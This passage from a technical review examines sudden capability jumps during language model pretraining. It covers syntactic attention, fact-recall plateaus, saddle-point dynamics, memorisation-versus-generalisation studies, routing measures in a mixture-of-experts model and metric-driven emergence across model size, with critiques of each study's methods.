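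The structure appeared abruptly between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, during a steep fall in the loss. At 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, this is roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens into training. Soon afterwards, the models began to improve on BLiMP, a test that uses pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The events occurred in the same order from all three random starting points, and the changes remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures instead of accuracy.

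They located each onset by finding the time t at which a curve f bends upwards most sharply:

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. This formula picks out a time on any curve, even a gradual one, so it can date a jump, but the evidence that a jump occurred comes from the curves themselves.

To test whether grammatical ability depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues changed what the model was training to minimise:

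total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

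Suppressing the structure lowered grammatical accuracy on BLiMP by seven percentage points. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop, because promoting the structure worsened the prediction loss even more without affecting BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong for BLiMP as a whole, since the suppressed models still reached 67%, and guessing would give 50%. Across ordinary runs, the amount of structure was also not correlated with grammatical ability.

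Brief suppression made the structure appear earlier and more strongly. It also produced slightly better models at 100,000 steps, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression lasted too long, the sudden rise never occurred, even after the researchers lifted it. Lifting suppression at around step 6,000 produced the worst models. At that point, a suppressed model was going through a separate fall in loss as it learned another way to predict words. Whether the sudden rise occurs therefore depends on what the model has already learned.

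### The plateau before factual recall

A language model has to store facts about particular people and places as well as general rules of language. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) studied this with invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which a program wrote up in varied sentences. The researchers trained a 44-million-parameter transformer and tested it on the same people in wordings it had not seen for them, so that it could not succeed just by memorizing sentences.

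Learning had three phases. The model first learned how common each attribute value was in the whole population. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal guesser would reach by knowing these frequencies but nothing about individuals. If there were 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, this level would be ln 200, or about 5.3. In the third phase, the model gradually learned who was born where. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

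During the plateau, the network was changing even though its performance was flat. To recall a person's birthplace, the model must use the person's name, which appears earlier in the sentence. Over the plateau, it attended increasingly to the name when predicting an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues argue that learning is slow until this attention develops, because the training signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name.

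They tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at various points in training, then training a second model from scratch with the saved patterns used throughout. Patterns from later in the plateau generally let the second model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed its plateau completely. Patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because they focused on the type of attribute and not on the name.

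Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. One, the statistical explanation, is that the model must read several biographies of the same person before it has enough evidence that attributes belong to individuals. This fits the plateau's nearly proportional growth with the number of people, since each person comes up less often when there are more of them. The other explanation is that training is stuck near a flat point in the loss landscape. The transplant experiment shows that the second model could start learning facts immediately if it already attended to the right tokens. This doesn't rule out the statistical explanation, because the first model may have needed several biographies per person to learn which tokens to attend to.

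When some people appeared in the training data much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Changing the data mixture during training gave better results than any fixed mixture tested.

### Stages marked by the local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for changes without first choosing an ability to measure. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its local learning coefficient, the measure of effective complexity from singular learning theory, at successive checkpoints. They treated the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off as boundaries between stages.

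This divided training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. In the second, it began to use word positions and learned longer common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning improved. Training from other random starting points divided into similar stages.

Changes in the coefficient, a general measure of complexity, coincide with changes in recognisable circuits, which is good evidence that the coefficient responds to something real. This is weaker evidence for the free-energy theory behind the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues apply that theory to ordinary training only as an analogy. The boundaries also depend on how they smoothed the curve and on their choice to measure its slope against the logarithm of training time. They expect changes in larger models to be more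 gradual.

### Jumps without a grokking delay

When a network groks, its training loss is already close to zero when held-out accuracy rises. The bump that accompanies induction heads appears in the training loss, so the model was still failing to predict much of its training text before the change. In single-pass pretraining, each batch is mostly new text, so training and held-out loss should fall together.

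The syntactic change appears as a fall in validation loss, and Chen and colleagues don't describe an earlier period in which the model had fitted its training text without generalising. Zucchet and colleagues' biography experiment is closer to a grokking experiment because the same people appear repeatedly in training. But in the division experiment, held-out loss rose as the model memorised, whereas during the biography plateau, loss on new wordings stays at the level of an informed guess. This suggests that the model has not yet stored many facts, either in a general form or by memorisation.

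The biography model also eventually learns something different from a rule of arithmetic. It can recognise a known fact in a new sentence, but it can't work out the birthplace of someone it has never read about. Zucchet and colleagues found that it began making overconfident guesses about unfamiliar people as soon as it acquired knowledge of the people in its training data.

These cases therefore show a jump and, to varying degrees, a new internal mechanism, but they lack the delay that defines grokking. They also don't establish a phase transition in the physical sense. Olsson and colleagues compared many model sizes but did not test whether the change became sharper with size, and the small number of checkpoints from their largest models would make that hard to judge.

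### Could a circuit still grow unseen?

These jumps might share a cause with grokking, even without a delay, if circuits in pretraining also grow before behaviour changes, as the circuit for modular addition did.

The biographies support this possibility best. Attention to names improved throughout the plateau, and the transplant experiment showed that the improvement was useful. Induction heads partly support it. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the previous-token heads formed one stage before the induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their contributions added up to a sharp change. The syntactic structure formed before grammatical accuracy rose, but its formation was visible in the loss, which fell steeply at the same time.

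The flat stretch has a different cause, however. In modular addition, memorised answers hide a general circuit that already produces useful answers. In pretraining, the parts that form early seem to be incomplete. A previous-token head cannot continue a pattern until another head uses its output, and attention to a name does not help until the network has stored something about that person.

Removing memorised answers from a language model at an early checkpoint could test whether they hide a working circuit. The ability should appear if the circuit already works, but not if it is incomplete. For factual recall, the transplant experiment suggests that the circuit is incomplete, because a second model given good attention patterns learns faster but still has to learn the facts.

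### Plateaus without memorisation

Smooth learning near a saddle point can also produce slow progress followed by rapid improvement. At a saddle point, the loss has zero slope but is not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. Training slows nearby because the slope is small, then speeds up as the network moves away. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network passes several such points and learns something new after each one.

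A network with only two parameters, u and v, shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies its input by q = uv and needs to multiply it by 1. Its loss is ½(1 − q)². If u and v start equal and training takes very small steps, q changes at the rate:

dq/dt = 2q(1 − q)

The rate is close to zero when q is small, because each parameter receives a training signal in proportion to the other. Starting from q = 0.000001 gives:

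| Training time | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.985 |
| Loss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.479 | 0.103 | 0.0001 |

By time 3, q has grown about 400-fold, but the loss is unchanged to three decimal places. The loss then collapses between times 5 and 9. The network does not memorise anything, cross a barrier or overfit, and its performance improves identically on training and new inputs. A second, separate pair of parameters that had to reach 0.5 instead of 1 would learn more slowly and produce another fall in loss after a plateau.

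The two-parameter network reproduces the main features of the pretraining cases, including hidden growth. Its two parts are of little use without each other, much like the two heads of an induction circuit. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the theory comes mainly from simplified linear networks, and that researchers have not fully established how it relates to the specialisation of heads in realistic transformers. The nearly proportional plateau in the biography experiments also suggests that the supply of evidence in the data matters, and the two-parameter network does not model that supply.

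A smoothly falling average loss could hide many such jumps if a model learns common skills earlier than rare ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that groups individual examples by the shape of their loss curves and finds concepts that a model learned suddenly without a visible change in the average loss. The induction bump, unusually, is visible in the average because copying repeated text helps predict so many tokens.

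### A transition seen only in word counts

If the average loss can hide a jump, other statistics might reveal one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes this claim for a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. The training and validation losses were smooth. At each checkpoint, the researchers generated text, divided it into windows of 21 words and counted how many words in each window also occurred in the training text. They called these words correct. They then calculated the index of dispersion:

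D = variance of the count / mean of the count

D is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events. The study interprets lower values as a sign of hidden order. Over training, D for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while D for incorrect words moved in the opposite direction. The study treats this swap, together with sharp changes at around steps 230 to 250, as evidence of a phase transition.

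The exchange needs no transition. Every window holds exactly 21 words. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the mean number of correct words is 21p and the variance is 21p(1 − p). This gives:

D for correct words = 1 − p

D for incorrect words = p

The two values are 0.9 and 0.1 when 10% of the words are correct, and 0.1 and 0.9 when 90% are correct. A model that learned to spell at a steady rate would produce the same swap. The study's other main statistic measures how far the counts depart from a Poisson distribution. It has the same problem, because counts in a window of fixed size depart further from that distribution as p rises.

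Two other observations don't follow from this arithmetic. The average length of correct words rose along an S-shaped curve from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 before falling. The study takes the peak as a sign that the model gets worse while crossing a barrier. But the number of different incorrect words can rise without errors becoming more frequent, because a model that starts to write longer strings has many more ways to be wrong. There are 26 possible one-letter strings and 17,576 possible three-letter strings.

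The five random starting points make it likely that the model did move fairly quickly from fragments to short words. The study did not examine the network's internals, and it used only one model size. It acknowledges that telling a critical phenomenon from a simple threshold effect would require finite-size scaling.

### Can such changes be foreseen?

Hidden growth would be useful if it warned of a new ability, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective. Researchers traced the syntactic structure and the recall circuit through saved checkpoints after training, as with the progress measures for modular addition. No one has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

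Forecasting an abrupt change would require choosing the measure and threshold in advance and counting false alarms. The survey mentions some attempts to predict outcomes, such as using small or partly trained models to forecast which passages a larger model will memorise, but these cover a narrow range of behaviour.

Researchers have also developed measures that take little enough computation to track during training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) tracks how similar the attention heads are to one another, which adds about 3% to the training time. On modular addition, similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 near the time of grokking, then fell as the heads took on different roles. A related measure of how much the heads differ had a correlation of 0.46 with the local learning coefficient across 11 checkpoints of one run, but with so few points the 95% interval ran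 from −0.20 to 0.82. Verma limits all these claims to modular arithmetic.

Any forecast also has to allow for differences between runs that start from different random parameters or use a different data order. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, van der Wal and colleagues found in 2025 that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across pretraining runs, but some runs differ substantially. The survey also describes a study of one million held-out tokens in five pretraining runs, which found that the loss on individual tokens changed suddenly at consistent points across runs. Models learned frequent tokens earlier and with less variation between runs.

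If a change comes at about the same point in every training run, an earlier run can predict it without any measurement of the network's internals. Induction heads formed after a similar number of training tokens in models of many sizes, so a small model would have given a fair estimate of when to expect them in a large one. An early-warning measure based on the network's internals would have to predict changes better than earlier runs do to be worth using, and it would be most valuable for abilities that small models never acquire.

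## Studies that look for delayed generalisation in pretraining

The jumps described in the last section came without a delay between fitting the training text and generalising. Several research groups think that pretraining contains such delays, but that they don't show up in the average loss. To look for one, they first have to decide what counts as training data and as held-out data for a model that reads most of its text only once.

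### Why single-pass training shows no gap

When every batch is new text, the training loss is measured on text the model has not yet seen, so it cannot separate from the held-out loss as it does in grokking. Researchers can find a gap only by comparing the model's loss on text it has already trained on with its loss on new text.

However, pretraining text is partly repetitive. It contains duplicates and reworded facts, and phrases such as "this book" appear often, while others such as "this sketch" appear rarely or never. A model could handle "this book" from memory but would need a rule for "this sketch".

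Some test items thus resemble the training half of an arithmetic table, and others the held-out half. The single-pass objection therefore rules out a visible gap in the overall loss, but generalisation on particular content could still be delayed.

### Memorisation without overfitting

An early study of memorisation during language model training used a simple measure. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first, given the text before it:

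M = positions where the top-ranked token is the real next token / all positions

When models were trained repeatedly on a dataset of 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to reach M = 0.9 and generally reached a higher M before overfitting began. Tirumala and colleagues date the start of overfitting to the first pass at which performance on validation text gets worse. Models memorised nouns and numbers before verbs and adjectives, perhaps because names and figures identify a particular passage.

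A language model can fit more and more of its training text while still improving on new text. In the division network, by contrast, held-out loss started to rise after about 100 steps.

However, M does not separate memorisation from generalisation. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the answer counts towards M whether the model remembers the passage or knows the fact. Tirumala and colleagues acknowledge that M can also be seen as accuracy. Subtracting the model's accuracy on comparable new text from M would come closer to measuring memorisation.

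This matters more for their other dataset, which had 39 billion tokens and was too large for repeated passes. They measured M on each batch as the model trained on it, and larger models again reached each threshold sooner. But if a batch is mostly new text, high accuracy on it may reflect generalisation.

### Copying after the loss levels off

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, compared the training loss with a separate test of copying from context. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. For each test item, they joined 50 strings of random tokens, then repeated the first 12 tokens of one string. The model had to continue with that string's last six tokens, which it could find only earlier in the input. Induction heads perform this task.

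The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues describe this as a special kind of grokking.

However, a language model's loss levels off well above zero because most text can't be predicted exactly, so a plateau doesn't show that the model has fitted its training text. The test also uses long strings of random tokens, which are rare in the training text.

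In their published replies to reviewers, Lv and colleagues accept that training loss does not fully capture saturation on their task. As another measure, they use how much better the model predicts late tokens in a sequence than early ones, following Olsson and colleagues. This gain levelled off after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens, long before copying accuracy stopped improving.

This is better evidence of a delay, because both measures concern the use of earlier text. But a model could learn to reuse names and phrases in ordinary prose before it can copy arbitrary tokens. The delay would then be between learning an easier task and learning a harder one, as in Murty and colleagues' work on sentence structure, where the models had already generalised to familiar kinds of sentence. The scoring may also make the jump look sharper. If an answer counts only when all six tokens are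 right, a model that copies each token correctly 70% of the time scores about 12%, and one that does so 95% of the time scores about 74%.

Lv and colleagues also varied the batch size. Copying appeared after about 38,000 steps with batches of 32, 64 or 128 sequences per processor, by which point the models had trained on roughly 10, 20 or 40 billion tokens. They compare this to Wang and colleagues' finding that dataset size barely affected the delay in grokking. The comparison is loose, because Lv and colleagues changed how much text went into each update, whereas Wang and colleagues changed how many facts the network had to learn. A plateau near a saddle point would also last for a certain number of steps at a given learning rate, so the result does not favour grokking over that explanation.

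Regularisation had mixed effects. Dropout moved the surge in copying from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion. Weight decay makes generalisation appear sooner on arithmetic tables, but Lv and colleagues don't report that it did the same for copying, only that it improved the final accuracy.

The influence of copying can also fall later in training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) follows the attention heads that favour copied answers in OLMo-2-7B and reports that their direct contribution to the answer peaked at 9 billion training tokens and had fallen by more than 85% at 336 billion. A researcher with widely spaced checkpoints could miss such a peak.

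### "Local" grokking in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model of practical size, with 7 billion parameters. The paper is the conference version of the one that called for adapting the definition of grokking. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

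They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. In each of four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry), they sampled 10,000 texts from the model's own pretraining data. They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was low and stayed near its final value:

loss ≤ ε, and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ, at that checkpoint and all later ones

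They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint.

Li and colleagues measured generalisation by lightly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions, then scoring it on benchmarks. They first removed the 10% of test items the model was most likely to have seen in training.

Texts met the criterion at very different times, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after enough of them had met it. That number was higher for mathematics and code than for the other two domains. Li and colleagues conclude that global grokking, in which most of the data go through the change together, does not occur in pretraining.

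They then looked for local grokking. They grouped the training texts by the step at which each one counted as memorised, and the test questions by the step from which the model answered them correctly almost every time. A program matched each training group to one test group, choosing the pairs that made the overall similarity in meaning as high as possible. Four pairs from mathematics gave these delays:

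| Training texts memorised at step | Matched questions stable from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as grokking that happens at different times for different data, with longer delays for harder material.

### How the grouping shapes the result

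The flat loss and the sudden rise in accuracy both follow from how the researchers formed the groups. If a model permanently masters 100 of 900 questions at each of nine checkpoints, its overall score climbs in a straight line. But if a researcher sorts the questions by when the model mastered them, each group's score jumps to 100% in a single step. Similarly, a training text joins a group only if its loss stays almost flat from that group's checkpoint onward.

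The delay itself is not fixed in this way, but it does depend on how the groups are matched. Li and colleagues concentrated on groups memorised early, because these leave more checkpoints to study. More of the possible partners for an early group also come later than it does. If nine groups on each side were matched at random, the four earliest training groups would all get later partners about one time in five.

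In the table, groups memorised later also have partners that stabilise later. Random matching would put four pairs in that order only one time in 24, which suggests more than chance. But difficulty could explain the pattern without any transition from memorising to generalising, since a model fits easy texts early and can answer easy questions early.

The spacing of the checkpoints also makes the delays uncertain. Questions that were stable at step 125,000 could have become stable at any point after step 5,000, so the first delay in the table could be close to zero. Each of the other delays could be wrong by about 120,000 steps in either direction.

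### Were the "memorised" texts memorised?

OLMoE had completed less than 0.5% of its training steps at step 5,000 and about a third by step 370,000. Because the run was nearly single-pass, the model had probably not yet been trained on most of the texts that Li and colleagues count as memorised at step 5,000. Low loss on text that a model has not been trained on is a form of generalisation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called it that, but they reserve "generalisation" for success on new tasks.

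The loss threshold, ε, is also lenient. A check on the chemistry texts used values from 1.5 to 2.0, and at those losses the model typically gives the right token a probability of only 13–22%. A text could meet the threshold because its style and vocabulary are predictable, even if the model couldn't reproduce it.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics checkpoints for three passes on mathematics questions before testing them. A rise in the score could therefore mean that pretraining had produced the skill, or that later checkpoints learn more from the same fine-tuning. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues make this criticism in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026). They also object that Li and colleagues define grokking by training loss alone, without a validation split.

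Li and colleagues fine-tuned with twice as many dimensions in the added weights and found similar correlations between routing and accuracy on common-sense questions. They also trained a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters, and tested it without fine-tuning. Its routing changed in the same way. These checks support their claims about routing but don't test the delays between matched groups.

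### Two measures of routing

Benchmark scores can rise while the loss barely moves, so Li and colleagues looked for an internal change that follows the scores more closely. They used the path each text takes through the model's experts.

The first measure compares the paths of different texts. For each text, a program ranks the experts at each layer by their average routing weight and keeps the top ones until their weights add up to more than 0.7. It then joins the lists from all layers into one string. The distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. For example, changing "3,1,5" to "3,1,4" takes one substitution.

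On average, this distance rose early in training and then fell slightly, with the overall averages staying between about 525 and 555. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that related texts had begun to share a computation. Paths for mathematics and code showed no steady convergence with each other, which supports this interpretation. The shared routing therefore seems specific to related texts, and a general change in how the router balances its load would not explain it.

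The second measure follows a single text from layer to layer. Let e_l be the average of the router's expert vectors at layer l, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, and let cos_l be the cosine similarity between e_l and e_(l+1). With L layers, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is:

C = 1 − (1/(L−1)) Σ cos_l / (largest cos_l)

Li and colleagues call C "pathway consistency", but a higher value means less even routing, according to both their formula and the explanation beside it. If three successive similarities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, C is 0. If they are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, C is 0.33. Yet Li and colleagues report that C rises with accuracy and describe this as routing becoming more consistent.

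Either the results use the opposite sign from the formula, or routing became more erratic as the model improved. The published plots do not show which is true. In one of them, the axis labels for the two measures appear to be swapped, with distances near 0.3 and consistencies near 690.

Because it divides by the largest similarity, C measures how even the similarities are and cannot show on its own whether they are high. Three similarities of 0.1 also give C = 0, although successive layers then have almost nothing in common.

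### What the correlations can support

Across checkpoints, the ordinary (Pearson) correlations with benchmark accuracy were:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between paths | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| "Consistency" C | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
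| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The routing measures track accuracy far more closely than the loss does. Li and colleagues propose using them to monitor generalisation during pretraining, because they need almost no extra computation and no fine-tuning or benchmarks.

However, the correlations rest on very few points. Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy began to rise steadily. Their rank correlations for mathematics and chemistry include 0.9487 and 0.3162, values that four or five checkpoints with tied scores would produce. Even with five independent points, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.997, and checkpoints from one training run are not independent.

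Any two quantities that move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98. The step number also rises with accuracy, so it is the obvious baseline for a routing measure. A routing measure would be informative if it predicted which of two checkpoints, taken at the same step in different runs, would score higher.

The same caution applies to the weak results for loss. In the example that Li and colleagues plot, validation loss changes by only about 0.01 across the checkpoints, so small fluctuations could determine the correlation. The results do show that loss is a poor guide to benchmark scores late in training, but that could be true with or without grokking.

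Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that shared paths improve generalisation. Their bound on the error grows with a quantity called the effective dimension:

d = Σ h_i / (h_i + λ)

The h_i are the eigenvalues of a table that records how similarly the model treats each pair of texts, and λ is the strength of regularisation. With four texts and λ = 1, d is 2 if the model treats each text separately (eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1) and 0.8 if it treats all four alike (eigenvalues 4, 0, 0 and 0).

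The proof assumes a fixed router and experts that stay close to their initial parameters, but the change of interest in OLMoE is in the routing. Kumar and colleagues also attribute the end of the delay to a network leaving the lazy regime that the proof assumes. The bound therefore makes it plausible that shared paths help, but does not explain why sharing would develop late.

### Splitting test sentences by exposure

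Muckatira and colleagues restored a version of the split between training and held-out data. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the models on BLiMP, the grammar test that Chen and colleagues used. Each item is a pair of sentences, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

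For each sentence pair, the researchers identified a critical phrase, the shortest continuous stretch that contains the error and the context needed to recognise it. For "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair went into the exposed group if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and into the unexposed group otherwise.

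The lag is the difference between the steps at which the two groups first reach 80% accuracy:

lag = t_unexposed(80%) − t_exposed(80%)

An arbitrary division of the sentences could also produce a lag. Muckatira and colleagues therefore made 1,000 random splits with the same group sizes and counted how many had a lag at least as large as the real one. If c splits did, the p-value is (c + 1)/1,001. Three runs of the 60-million-parameter model gave:

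| Grammatical contrast | Lag in steps, by run | Runs with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 2 | 300, 900, not measurable | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

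In the run marked as not measurable, the unexposed group never reached 80%. The exposed group also generally led in the smaller and larger models.

This design avoids several objections to the OLMoE study. Both groups contain the same kind of test item, the model needs no fine-tuning, and the researchers assigned sentences to groups by what the training text contained, not by the model's performance.

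### Selection of the grammatical contrasts

Muckatira and colleagues analysed five of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. They dropped 19 sets that the models learned too early and 27 that the models never learned well. They then removed sets without a suitable short phrase, sets with fewer than 100 exposed pairs, and sets whose unexposed group never reached 80%, which left six. For their main analysis, they kept only the sets with a significant lag in at least two runs, which excluded the second determiner–noun set.

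A study that keeps only the cases with a lag will always find one, so the fair result is five out of six. That is still far more than chance would give, because a set would pass this test less than 1% of the time if the runs were independent and the split made no difference.

The earlier filters removed sets that the models learned at once, which might have had no measurable lag, and sets whose unexposed group never reached 80%, which might have had very long ones. The six remaining sets therefore cannot show how common lags are across grammar.

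### Exposure or word frequency?

The random splits show that the exposed sentences differ from the unexposed ones in some way that affects learning, but not that exposure to the phrase is the cause. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens tend to contain common words, and a model learns common words first. It might handle "this book" before "this sketch" even if "this book" never appeared in the training text. A random split mixes common and rare words in both groups, so it cannot rule this out.

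The timing makes word frequency a serious alternative explanation. In the median run for the first subject–verb set, the unexposed group reached 80% at step 600. The lag was 300 to 500 steps across the three runs, so the exposed group must have reached 80% between steps 100 and 300. The training loss was still above 6 then, so the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.2% or less. A model at that stage has learned little beyond which words are common.

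The model had also read at most 15% of the training text. Muckatira and colleagues count a phrase as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so some of the exposed phrases had probably not appeared yet. Early success on sentences containing those phrases cannot come from remembering them. Testing the model just before and just after each phrase first appears would distinguish the two explanations.

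Muckatira and colleagues mention earlier work that found word frequency had only a small effect on performance in grammatical tasks. But that work tested fully trained models, and the lag here appears in the first few hundred steps of training.

### How close is this to grokking?

The lags are much shorter than those in the first grokking experiment. For irregular past participles, the unexposed group took roughly 2 to 2.5 times as long as the exposed group to reach 80%. The ratio for modular division in the grokking experiment was about 1,000.

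The model had also reached only 80% accuracy on the exposed group when the comparison began, whereas grokking starts from a near-perfect fit. The training loss was still falling quickly, from 7.6 at step 100 to 4.0 at step 2,000.

The improvement was also not very abrupt on a continuous measure. Muckatira and colleagues recorded the log probability the model assigned to the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. For the first determiner–noun set, this margin rose from −2.34 at step 200 to 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000, while accuracy rose from 17% to 72% to 90%.

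The model also changed internally. For the first determiner–noun set, one head's attention from the noun to its determiner had increased by about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the time the unexposed group reached 80%. The difference between the model's representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also spread over more directions.

A before-and-after comparison cannot link these changes to the lag, because many things change in a model's first thousand steps. The excluded determiner–noun set would have been a useful control. If the same changes occurred there, they would be part of learning the grammar and would not explain a delay. The analysis also does not identify a memorising circuit that is replaced by a general one, as happens in modular addition.

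The comparison between model sizes has a similar weakness. The smallest model generalised earlier than the largest on most of the sets, and Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns sooner. But they trained the largest model at half the learning rate. Lv and colleagues found that a lower learning rate delays copying, so the learning rate alone might explain the difference.

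### What a decisive experiment would control

Researchers can combine existing methods into a much stronger test, in which the most important control would be assigning exposure at random. They could write many test items of equal difficulty, insert a random half into the pretraining text at recorded steps, and keep the other half out. They would also have to search the rest of the text for close paraphrases. Both groups would then have the same word frequency and difficulty on average, and researchers would know exactly when each inserted item appeared in training. Invented facts, like the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used, make this easier because no other text contains information about them.

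Researchers should test both groups on the same task with the same continuous measure, without fine-tuning. They would need to set the groups and thresholds before looking at the results, save checkpoints often enough to locate a short lag, and repeat the run from several random starting points.

Researchers would also need to vary how often each inserted item appears, since one exposure may be too few for the model to memorise it. If the model groks, the loss on the inserted items should fall almost to its minimum while the loss on matching new items stays flat or rises, and the loss on the new items should fall only later. If the mechanism resembles the one in small networks, including more distinct examples of the same rule should shorten the delay, and removing the memorised answers should reveal a working general circuit.

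## Jumps across model size, and how far the metric creates them

The best-known claim about sudden gains in language models compares models of different sizes, rather than checkpoints of a single model during training. Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 language models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, a model size that took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

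Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, later beat chance without a major design change.

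The horizontal axis of these plots is model size or training compute, not time within one run, so they cannot show a delay after memorisation.

The model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion scored above chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

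### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring method can produce such jumps. They start from the common finding that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as a power of its number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

Here c is a constant. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly:

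exact matches = (per-token accuracy)^L = exp(−L × loss)

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average wrong tokens per answer | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Exact matches | 0.1% | 4% | 21% | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test of 100 questions would usually record the first model's 0.1% as zero, which makes the ability look absent. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors aren't independent, but find that the approximation resembles the published curves.

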